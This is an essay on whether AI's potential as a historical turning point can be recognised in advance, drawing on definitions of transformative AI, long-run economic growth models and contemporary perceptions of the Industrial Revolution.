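# Can AI's long-run turning points be identified in advance?

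## What would it mean to identify a turning point in advance?

Historians and economists call a period a turning point when a society's long-run course is permanently different afterwards. The usual examples are the agricultural revolution, when hunter-gatherers became settled farmers, and the Industrial Revolution, which brought mechanised manufacturing and factories, first to Britain. Many people now think artificial intelligence (AI) belongs on this list. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that "we are approaching an inflection point in human history" in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens a volume of papers from a 2025 conference of American economists. Even if this is true, people may not be able to know it in advance, and nobody can tell whether they can until the claim is more exact.

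### Trends and the ways they turn

A macrotrend is a change in a society-wide quantity, such as output, population or machine capability, that keeps its direction for decades. A turning point is a lasting change in a macrotrend's level, growth rate or direction. Even a severe recession is not a turning point if it ends after two years with output back on its old path.

The table starts with an economy that produces 100 units a year and grows by 2% a year. It shows what happens to that economy if nothing changes and under each kind of turn.

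| What happens at the start | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; growth stays at 2% | 122 | 269 | 724 |
| Level: output jumps by 10% once, then grows at 2% as before | 134 | 296 | 797 |
| Growth rate: growth rises to 3% and stays there | 134 | 438 | 1,922 |
| Direction: output starts to shrink by 1% a year and goes on shrinking | 90 | 61 | 37 |

The jump in level leaves output permanently 10% above its old path. The effect of the change in growth rate compounds, so after a century output is more than two and a half times what it would have been. Yet in the tenth year both economies stand at 134, so an observer with only that year's figure could not tell which change had occurred.

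In mathematics, an inflection point has a narrower meaning. It is the point where a curve that was bending upwards starts to bend downwards, or the reverse. Suppose the share of households that own some device goes from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% over equal stretches of time. The gains are 15, 25, 25 and 15 percentage points, so the inflection point is at 50%, where adoption is fastest and begins to slow. On the S-shaped curve that many new products follow, the inflection point is therefore the start of the slowdown, which is nearly the opposite of what people mean by the phrase. The economy whose growth rises from 2% to 3% has no inflection point, because steady exponential growth bends upwards at any positive rate, both before and after the change. Agrawal and his co-editors use the phrase loosely to mean a very large turning point, as do most writers on AI.

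### General purpose technologies

Much of the argument about AI uses the economic concept of a general purpose technology (GPT, an abbreviation unrelated to OpenAI's models). This is a technology that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past examples, and semiconductors and computers as likely present ones. Its third condition, prompting further inventions, means that when the technology improves, research and development becomes more productive in the industries that use it.

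Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, lengthen the list to six characteristics:

- The technology develops together with a cluster of others that support it.
- It makes possible many downstream inventions.
- Some of its effects reshape economic, social or political structures.
- It has no close substitute.
- It has applications across much or all of the economy.
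- It starts out crude.

The condition about substitutes keeps out the felt-tipped pen, which has plenty of uses and plenty of rivals.

Bekar and his co-authors deliberately leave any effect on national productivity or growth out of their definition of a general purpose technology. Other economists have included a long-lasting effect on the whole economy in theirs. Bekar and his colleagues argue that nobody can then ask whether general purpose technologies have such effects, because the definition excludes those that don't. They give the example of lasers, which hospitals, shops and astronomers all use. Many later developments would have been impossible without lasers, but they fitted into the existing economy and never disrupted it as most general purpose technologies did.

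Calling AI a general purpose technology is a claim about how it spreads and what it makes possible. It does not by itself imply anything about growth, or that such technologies are rare. Bekar and colleagues report that some scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought that every period has a handful. People easily move from calling AI a general purpose technology to making much larger claims about it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for instance, puts AI as a new general purpose technology and AI as the equivalent of the Industrial Revolution under a single heading.

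### What "transformative AI" has meant

The term for the grand claim is transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was giving the background to a plan by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, to make the potential risks of advanced AI a major priority. He defined transformative AI by its effect, not by the kind of machine that produces it, unlike terms such as artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. An AI system could be transformative through its work in a few fields of science, for example, while lacking most human abilities.

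Karnofsky saw that this left a great deal to judgment, and he added a more detailed version. AI would also count if it met any one of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, and people later came to credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
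- It took the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre, and that technology itself became the main driver of the transition.

Of the three conditions, an observer could check only the one about jobs and wages at the time. The other two can't be checked until the transition has happened, or is at least so far along that its main cause is plain. A definition based on effects is a sensible way to say what matters, but it can't be fully applied until afterwards.

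In a later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the phrase misunderstood it. He partly blamed common talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death, both world wars, and the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions" implied by talk of a fourth.

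Muehlhauser's complaint is fair, but even people who attach numbers to "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" don't agree on how large a change it means. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites an estimate that productivity growth in England rose from about 2% to 5% per decade with the age of steam. It calculates that growth in world output per head rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year with the second industrial revolution, and from 1.20% to 2.50% with the digital one. By these figures, each revolution multiplied growth by a little over two, and in the paper's scenario of a new industrial revolution, AI does the same. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for productivity in one country and the others are for world output per head. Still, the later revolutions look about as large as the first by this measure, whereas they look minor in Muehlhauser's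 charts.

Economists who write about transformative AI often set a higher threshold. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, mention one proposed threshold of 30% annual growth in real output, about ten times the average of the industrial age. In the paper's 2025 version, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, they settle on growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) of at least three to five times the historical average. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) bases its definition on capability instead of growth, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. It then quotes Karnofsky's definition as if it were equivalent, which it is not. If AI doubled the rate of growth, that would be a new industrial revolution by the climate paper's definition,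 but not transformative AI by the one Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, deal with the muddle by splitting the term into levels.

| Level | Change it could bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and their effect on war |
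| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life, typically with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, but extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends that looked permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

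They call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it has by the time the change has occurred. Electricity qualifies because society now depends on it so heavily that removing it would probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons qualify because the knowledge of how to build them has changed how the great powers weigh their decisions. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how much they change). What Karnofsky calls transformative AI is "radically transformative AI" in this scheme. The middle level, plain "transformative AI", covers what many economists have in mind when they compare AI to electricity.

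Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define every level by AI's *potential* for such change because, they say, nobody can be certain beforehand which level a given kind of AI will reach. They also point out that no single technology is a precedent for the radical level. Both earlier revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies and other social factors, which makes it harder to predict such a change from any one invention.

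### Four tasks

Identifying a turning point in advance could mean naming the trend that will matter, predicting when the turn will come, estimating its size, or foreseeing whether its effects will be good or bad. These tasks get harder in roughly that order. Understanding what a technology could do may be enough to name the trend. Predicting the date also requires some idea of how fast people will improve and adopt the technology, and estimating the size requires a view of how the rest of the economy will adapt. Whether the effects are good or bad depends on what people choose to do with the technology, including people not yet born. The order doesn't always hold, since anyone can see that a large nuclear war would be a disaster without knowing when one might happen.

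The electronic computer shows all four. Naming it was hard because engineers often build such machines for specific uses, and Bekar and his co-authors count the computer among the technologies that unexpectedly became general purpose technologies. Dating it is still hard. In their view, the computer was clearly not a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but there was no definite point in between when it became one. Other economists start the "IT era" in 1971, which Bekar and his co-authors consider somewhat arbitrary.

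The size of the computer's effect is still in dispute. The climate paper's averages show world growth per head doubling with the digital revolution, but they also reflect everything else that changed after 1970, and in Muehlhauser's charts the digital revolution is far smaller than the first Industrial Revolution. It is also hard to tell whether the effect was good or bad. Computers enabled the internet, which enabled social media, which changed how people conduct politics. Someone in 1950 who correctly foresaw a computer in every home would have had no reason to foresee that change, and people who have lived with social media for years still disagree about whether it has done more good than harm.

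Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the next. Observers recognized early that biotechnology and nanotechnology could become general purpose technologies. Hydrogen fuel cells also had many of the right characteristics, as Bekar and colleagues note, but engineers had not made them efficient enough to spread through the economy. Observers have consistently named AI as a candidate, but forecasts of its timing have changed sharply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace a single question on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, about when a general AI system would arrive. The median answer was 2062 in 2020, 2042 about two years later, and 2032 by late 2024. Forecasters may also expect a large effect without knowing whether it will be good or bad. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that governments might one day use AI for central economic planning, with results that could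 be very good or very bad.

"In advance" is also ambiguous. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy note, Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. If so, an observer who recognised the revolution in 1830 would have done so after its impact was more or less guaranteed but before most of it had occurred. The same ambiguity applies to AI forecasts, since Muehlhauser is concerned that developments in the next few decades could settle an outcome that people would feel only afterwards.

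Karnofsky named the trend and described the scale, but he thought the only defensible position on the date was very high uncertainty. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more, and said he relied less on surveys and extrapolated trends than on detailed discussions with a few technical advisers. Forecasters often begin judging such a figure by comparing it with a base rate, which is how often something of that kind has happened in the past. The base rate gives a starting estimate, before considering what is special about the case. Karnofsky's own count of two epochal transitions in about 10,000 years gives roughly 0.4% for any twenty-year span, while a count that begins 300 years ago, and so contains only the Industrial Revolution, gives nearly 7%.

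## Which past changes altered the long-run course of societies?

Any such base rate depends on which past events count as cases. Karnofsky, like most people, counted the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but history books describe dozens of other events as world-changing. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, the 2017 study that his six charts come from, Muehlhauser tried to find out which of these events show up in numerical data.

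### Six measures over three thousand years

Muehlhauser listed what makes a life go well, including health, income, happiness, social ties and the power to live as one wants. He then searched for estimates of each that went back to about 1000 BCE. He found nothing usable on happiness or social ties. He chose six measures for the rest, and the table shows how he filled in values for the centuries before 1800.

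| Measure | Figures before 1800 |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | A slowly rising line, based on historians' view that it fluctuated between 25 and 30 years |
| Income per head | World estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | A nearly flat line, since estimates begin in 1820 |
| Energy capture (food, fuel and raw materials per person) | Estimates by the historian Ian Morris, for the leading regions of West and East only |
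| War-making capacity | Morris's scores for the same leading regions |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Zero, since the dataset begins in 1800 |

Muehlhauser used war-making capacity, an odd measure of well-being, as a proxy for technology in general because a society that can fly bombs across the world can also fly passengers, and because historians know a lot about past armies.

All six measures improve sharply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy had changed by perhaps five years in all the earlier centuries, then rose by about 36 years by 2000. Income per head stayed between about $90 and $200 a year (in 1990 dollars) until 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. A chart that includes the last figure makes earlier incomes look flat, even though a fall from $200 to $100 would have halved people's incomes. The chart's scale exaggerates the contrast,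 but the relative difference is also large. The highest pre-industrial income was a little over twice the lowest, and income in 2000 was more than thirty times the pre-industrial high.

Disasters barely show in long-run trends either, because populations recovered. By Muehlhauser's estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people and Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5%, and neither had a lasting effect on world population. He concludes that recorded history has no downturn comparable to the upturn of the Industrial Revolution. He guesses, "somewhat arbitrarily", that he would start to worry about such a downturn if a catastrophe killed 15% of humanity within three decades.

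The ancient half of the chart is much less reliable than the modern half. The lines for life expectancy, poverty and democracy are flat before 1800 because Muehlhauser drew them flat, so they could not have shown any effect of the rise or fall of Rome. He says true figures for life expectancy would include downward spikes. The energy and war series leave out most of the world, and he thinks a global energy series would rise somewhat less steeply. None of these faults could hide a thirtyfold rise in income, so the chart is fairly reliable on the size of the modern change, but it is poor evidence about which earlier events mattered most.

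It also dates an effect, which may come long after its cause. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the rise, and says this assumption is "quite plausibly wrong". If the rise depended on scientific habits formed in the 1600s, those habits would have been a turning point that didn't show in any of the six lines for over a century. A disaster that prevented an earlier take-off would never show in them. Muehlhauser doubts that this ever happened, since Heron of Alexandria had a working steam engine in antiquity and no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing.

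### Growth as a sequence of regimes

Muehlhauser's series start too late to include the agricultural revolution. For periods that early, economists have only estimates of total output, based mainly on population. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits curves to two million years of such estimates. It describes history as a few "growth modes", long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate.

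His simplest model adds several exponential curves together. In a world where nearly everyone hunts and gathers and a few people farm, farming output grows hundreds of times faster than foraging output, but at first it is so small that the total hardly changes. Once farming is as large as foraging, total output soon grows at farming's rate, although neither sector's growth rate has changed. If regimes change this way, the next one exists well before the turning point, as something small that is growing unusually fast.

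Hanson preferred a second model, which has an extra parameter for whether a new regime replaces the old one or complements it. Replacement makes the change sudden, while complementarity makes it gradual. By his estimates, farming replaced foraging, since the two competed for land and labour, while industry complemented farming.

| Regime | Doubling time in the simple sum | Doubling time in the preferred model |
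|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years (dominant from 4700 BCE) | 909 years (from 4856 BCE) |
| Unnamed intermediate regime | 58 years (from 1730) | None |
| Industry | 15 years (from 1903) | 6.3 years (from 2020) |

The 2020 date looks strange. In the preferred model, the industrial transition is so gradual that the economy was still in the middle of it during the twentieth century, and its growth was speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

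In Hanson's preferred model, each regime grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. He calculated that if the next jump were as large as one of the past jumps, the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Assuming that each regime lasts for a similar number of its own doublings, he dated the jump to 2067 or 2075. A slightly different assumption gave 1976 or 1996, but both years had passed without a jump by the time he published. In the final version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new regime within a century, with a doubling time in days.

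"Weakly" is the right word because Hanson had only three past jumps to work from, and one of them is the change from the growth of animal brains, which he measured from fossils, to the growth of the foraging economy. He tested the models by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition around 2060, although it got almost the same doubling time for industry as before (6.4 years). Hanson concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rate estimates. But industry had already been growing for a century by 1900, so he was testing the models on a turn already under way.

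### Growth that feeds on itself

The economist Michael Kremer, in 1993, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, did without separate regimes. In their models a single law covers the whole of history, and the economy grows faster because it is larger. The core of it is one equation:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is output (or population, in Kremer's work), a is a constant that sets the pace, and b measures how strongly a larger Y speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises with output.

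The case b = 1 is the easiest to follow. The growth rate is then proportional to output, so each time output doubles, the growth rate doubles and the next doubling takes half as long. Here is an economy whose first doubling takes 100 years:

| Year | Output | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% a year |
| 100 | 2 | 1% |
| 150 | 4 | 2% |
| 175 | 8 | 4% |
| 187.5 | 16 | 8% |

The doublings take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 200 years, and output is infinite in year 200. The exact solution gives the same result: output at time t is Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting level. Output has doubled when the denominator falls to one half, and it becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, which takes twice as long.

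For other values of b, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last. With b = 0.55 that is about 68%, and growth reaches infinity after roughly 315 years instead of 200. Any positive b eventually leads to such a point, which mathematicians call a singularity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to 2,000 years of population figures and announced that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date, but the curve had fitted the past well.

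Kremer used population estimates going back a million years and found b to be between about 1.0 and 1.2. Roodman used output since 10,000 BCE and got 0.55. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had estimated 2052, give or take ten years.

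None of them expects infinite output. Johansen and Sornette read a singularity as a sign of a coming "change of regime". Roodman takes his result to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look. It might take off again or collapse after using up natural resources it depends on.

One reason to expect growth to behave like this is that more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and until recently more output meant that more children survived to have ideas of their own. Ideas are special because any number of people can use the same one at once. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation people double the first three, which doubles output, just as a second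 copy of the economy would. If they double technology too, every worker and machine produces twice as much, and output reaches four. With four times as much to invest, the next generation triples everything, and output rises ninefold to 36.

Textbook growth models avoid the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of output. Roodman objects that these models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. He finds that steady growth almost never occurs once output can affect every input, including technology.

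### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The loop broke in the twentieth century, when higher incomes stopped leading to more children. This happened through the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high birth and death rates to low ones. World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

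Economists usually explain this by a trade-off between the number of children and what parents can spend on each. *What Was the Industrial Revolution?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, builds on Gary Becker's version of the idea. As technology improves, education pays better, so parents choose to have fewer children and teach them more. The progress that the loop produced therefore eventually weakened it. Biology also limited the loop's speed, since people can only have children so fast. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts the shortest plausible doubling time at around 10 to 20 years, unless fertility changed radically or machines could do the work of people.

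The timing fits. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses DeLong's figures, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The doubling times shrink from about 1,000 years to 15, for the doubling that ended in 1975, then lengthen to 20 years and more. Still, falling birth rates need not stop growth from accelerating, because people can put extra output into research and schooling as well as into children. One of Roodman's simulations includes a shift from more children to better-educated ones, and growth still explodes. He finds the steadiness of recent growth hard to explain. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even as population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. He thinks that without a good theory of why growth should be steady, it is hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the older pattern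 of accelerating growth.

### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Growth has sped up over the long run in both Hanson's model and Roodman's. In Hanson's, the growth rate was roughly steady for thousands of years and then jumped, while in Roodman's it tended to rise gradually. A forecaster can extrapolate a gradual rise, but can't tell from the growth rate before a jump when the jump will come. To choose between the models, researchers need to know whether growth was already speeding up in the millennia before the Industrial Revolution.

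Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data are not good enough to tell whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps. He says Kremer's regressions show only that population growth is faster than it used to be, which would also be true if it had jumped once or twice. He also collected radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. If growth did not accelerate smoothly, he thinks it most likely stayed below a rough ceiling in each era without following a simple pattern, unlike Hanson's neat curves.

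The early figures are as rough as Garfinkel says. One database that Roodman uses puts the margin of error for world population at 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates most researchers use for the ancient world, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Income estimates are even rougher. By DeLong's method, income per head rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, but in Angus Maddison's estimates, which Roodman prefers, it fell from $467 to $453. Roodman fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rises and falls with population, so in his series income per head drops after the Black Death, when historians think survivors in Europe grew richer.

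Roodman tested whether such errors could explain his result by scaling the early figures down, and then up, by large amounts. The median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But each test shifted all the early figures in the same direction, while Garfinkel worries about errors that differ from one date to the next, which could create or hide an acceleration in any particular millennium.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly attacked the claim that b equals 1, even though any b above zero leads to a singularity. He also defended Kremer for checking whether his model's errors were random, a test that most wrong models should fail. Those who prefer separate jumps, he said, had offered no statistical model that could be tested in the same way. Another commenter pointed out that three exponential curves have more adjustable numbers than one accelerating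 curve, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them, but agreed that the data can't show whether growth was speeding up much before the Industrial Revolution.

Roodman also conceded that output rose more than his model predicted. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the earlier nineteenth-century figures. Three such surprises in a row are hard to attribute to chance. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) found the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend in a plot of doubling times against output, but calls its analysis "very crude".

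The evidence favours at least one real jump in growth, around 1800, but leaves open whether there were earlier ones. Roodman adds that jumps are no more reassuring than smooth acceleration, because Hanson's model also implies a much faster economy to come. Recent growth has been slower than both Roodman's model and Hanson's preferred one predicted. By Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double after 2000, while in Hanson's preferred model the economy was still speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

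### Escaping the limits of land

If growth did jump around 1800, a specific change should explain it. *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes that Britain stopped depending on land. The essay draws on a 2025 paper by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who fitted a flexible growth model to centuries of British data on population, wages, capital and land rents.

Before industry, land provided food, wood for fuel, fodder for horses and wool for cloth, and the supply of land could barely grow. Suppose a third of output depends on land, so that landowners receive a third of all income. If the numbers of workers and tools both double while land stays fixed, output rises by only 59% and each worker produces about a fifth less. If only a tenth of output depends on land, output rises by 87% and each worker produces 7% less. The economy can then grow much further before scarce land limits it,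 even if nobody becomes better at farming or spinning.

From 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly, but land rents stayed almost flat. Had land mattered as much as before, it would have become scarcer relative to everything else and rents would have soared, so land's share of the economy must have been falling. The essay attributes this to steam power and coal, which let people get from mines the energy they had been getting from fields and forests. In its account, towns and early industry had been growing since 1600, but land still limited their growth until steam spread around 1800.

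The evidence from rents is stronger than the evidence for steam, which the essay infers mostly from timing. The account also covers only one country, while Hanson and Roodman model the world. But it explains how growth could change abruptly after centuries of slow preparation, which neither of their equations does. It also distinguishes the agricultural revolution from the industrial one in a way that output figures can't, because farming greatly raised what people could produce but left them just as dependent on land.

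### What the models would have predicted in 1750

For a forecaster in 1750 who knew everything that economists now believe about output up to that date, the simplest prediction would have been that the growth rate of the farming era would continue. At that rate, output doubled every 909 years, so the world economy would have been about 28% larger in 2019 than in 1700, but by Roodman's figures it was 185 times larger.

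A forecaster using Kremer's model would at first have done far better. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the last doubling of that era took about 195 years and ended in 1765, shortly after our forecaster's time. If b = 1, each later doubling should take half as long as the one before.

| Doubling after 1765 | Predicted year | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1863 | 1860 |
| Second | 1911 | 1900 |
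| Third | 1936 | 1940 |
| Fourth | 1948 | 1960 |
| Fifth | 1954 | 1975 |
| Infinite output | 1960 | Never |

For 175 years this would have looked like one of the best forecasts ever made. Much of that is luck, because the data up to 1765 gave no particular reason to choose b = 1. The doublings of that era took about 1,000, 570 and 195 years. If each later doubling time had shrunk by the same ratio as the first two, output would have become infinite around 2024. Using the ratio between the last two instead gives a date around 1866. Roodman's own model, fitted to data up to 1700, would have predicted faster growth, but it would have treated the actual output of 1820 as a one-in-twenty outcome.

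If applied in 1750, Hanson's method would have given a good estimate of how much growth would speed up, but a very poor estimate of when. Growth had jumped twice before, from brain growth to foraging and from foraging to farming. Under farming, the economy doubled every 909 years. Another jump of similar size would have reduced that to four to six years, close to the 6.3 years Hanson later estimated for industry, though the world economy has never actually doubled that fast. But if farming had lasted for as many doublings as foraging, the new regime would have arrived around the year 3200. Even this test is too favorable to the method, because Hanson used data from after 1750 to help estimate farming's growth rate.

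The substitution account gives no date from output figures. To use it, a forecaster would have needed to recognize that land was the constraint and that coal could replace land, which is a judgment about engines and mines. Nobody in 1750 had the output figures anyway, since economists only began to assemble them in the twentieth century.

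## Do people recognise turning points while they live through them?

A forecaster in 1750 had no output figures, but people who lived through the next eighty years could see the mills and steam engines. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1830. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, all ruled out the kind of growth that followed. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Malthus his essay on population in 1798, and Ricardo his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1817.

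The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, thinks ordinary people did no better. A man in the street in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution, but he would have been astonished to learn that he was living through another one, which later generations would consider more important. The same contrast appears in Emma Rothschild's book on Smith and the French thinker Condorcet, which tries to see the period as people saw it then. According to Kennedy's review of the book, *Hands hidden, change unseen* (2001), the French Revolution appears on page 2 and the Industrial Revolution on page 44, in passing.

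### Why the economists ruled out lasting growth

Smith, Malthus and Ricardo had good reasons for their view. All three started from the economy's dependence on land, which could not grow as labour and capital could. Even making iron and pottery required land, because furnaces and kilns burned wood or charcoal.

As such an economy grew, they argued, farmers would have to plough poorer land or work the old land harder, so wages and profits would fall and expansion would eventually stop. Better methods could postpone this, but they saw no way to prevent it. Ricardo attributed it to "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land." Wrigley's later chapter *The classical economists* (2016) adds that all three knew England had advanced a great deal over the previous two centuries, but saw no reason why most people should be better off at the end of an expansion than at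 the beginning.

Smith also had a precedent in the Netherlands, which had grown rich a century before England. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) describes how he used interest rates to judge how much more the Dutch economy could grow. The Dutch government could borrow at 2%, while the English government paid 3% in peacetime. Smith inferred that the Dutch were running out of profitable investments and had nearly acquired their "full complement of riches". He expected England to reach the same state a little later.

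Wrigley thinks Smith's comparison of England with the Dutch Republic was sound. About 40% of Dutch workers were in agriculture in the 1670s, and England had a similar share in 1800. A third of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people by 1700, but the Dutch economy then stagnated, and by 1800 the urban share was below 30%. Smith was in effect using a base rate, since earlier bursts of growth had ended, including the Dutch one, which most resembled England's.

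His forecast failed because the English economy was ceasing to depend on land. Wrigley estimates, on the economics website VoxEU, that coal supplied about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half in the first decade of the 1700s, 61% in the 1750s and 92% in the 1850s. Much of the shift had therefore happened before Smith wrote. But at first coal provided only heat. Most mechanical work still depended on human and animal muscle, and therefore on food and fodder from the land, until engineers developed steam engines that could turn heat into motion. Someone who knew that Londoners heated their homes with coal had no particular reason to think it would free the whole economy from the limits of the soil. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill still thought that diminishing returns from land must eventually limit manufacturing too, although he also found reasons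 to be less pessimistic.

### Fifteen per cent in a working life

Britain's economic growth between 1760 and 1831 was hard to see at the time. Output per head rose by only about 0.35% a year, according to estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that Wrigley uses. That adds up to about 15% over a forty-year working life, and a single bad harvest could hide several years of progress.

Most of this growth came late in the period. Crafts estimates it at 0.01% a year from 1760 to 1780, 0.35% from 1780 to 1801 and 0.52% from 1801 to 1831. Output per head had hardly changed in the sixteen years before Smith published his book, after growing by about 0.31% a year in the six decades before 1760. From 1830 to 1870, income per head grew by almost 2% a year, enough to more than double it in a working life.

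Economists have struggled to measure the change even in retrospect. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. Crafts's 1985 figures imply a rise of 29%, which some historians think is too low. Experts with archives and more than a century of hindsight have differed by a factor of three, so Smith could hardly have judged the trend by looking around him.

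In particular trades, however, the change was dramatic. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, reports Crafts's estimates for separate industries:

| Industry | Growth per year, 1700–1760 | Growth per year, 1760–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1.37% | 7.57% |
| Iron | 0.60% | 4.10% |
| Linen | 1.25% | 1.44% |
| Leather | 0.25% | 0.57% |

After 1760, cotton output doubled every nine or ten years. But cotton, iron and the other modernising industries made up only about a tenth of the economy in 1760, so their growth barely affected the total. If a tenth of an economy grows by 4% a year and the rest by 1%, the whole economy grows by 1.3%, and the fast-growing part takes about 75 years to become as large as the rest. The new industries were also clustered in a few districts, such as south Lancashire. Jane Austen's novels hardly mention them, but she lived mostly in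 the south of England.

### People who did notice

Many people noticed the Industrial Revolution while they were living through it, and some used the word "revolution". *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) quotes the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". Combe explained that one large water wheel could spin more than 4,000 threads at once. In 1812 the poet Robert Southey blamed machinery for a "moral revolution" over the previous forty years, which he thought had harmed the poor most. Two years later, the merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the speed of recent progress in manufacturing "exceeds all credibility".

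Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, mentions a Frenchman's remark in 1799 that the Industrial Revolution had begun in France. Komlos takes the remark seriously because he thinks all of Europe was industrialising and that French output per head grew as impressively as Britain's in the eighteenth century. Anyone who thinks of the Industrial Revolution as British would say that the Frenchman recognised the event but placed it in the wrong country. Another Frenchman had already written in the 1770s that a "great revolution" was under way in European commerce.

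Mokyr concludes from comments like Colquhoun's that it is "simply and patently false" to say that contemporaries were unaware of the Industrial Revolution. Wrigley notes that the term became common only towards the end of the nineteenth century, and takes this as indirect evidence that they were unaware of it. Mokyr replies that hardly anyone in the Roman Empire can have described themselves as living in "classical antiquity".

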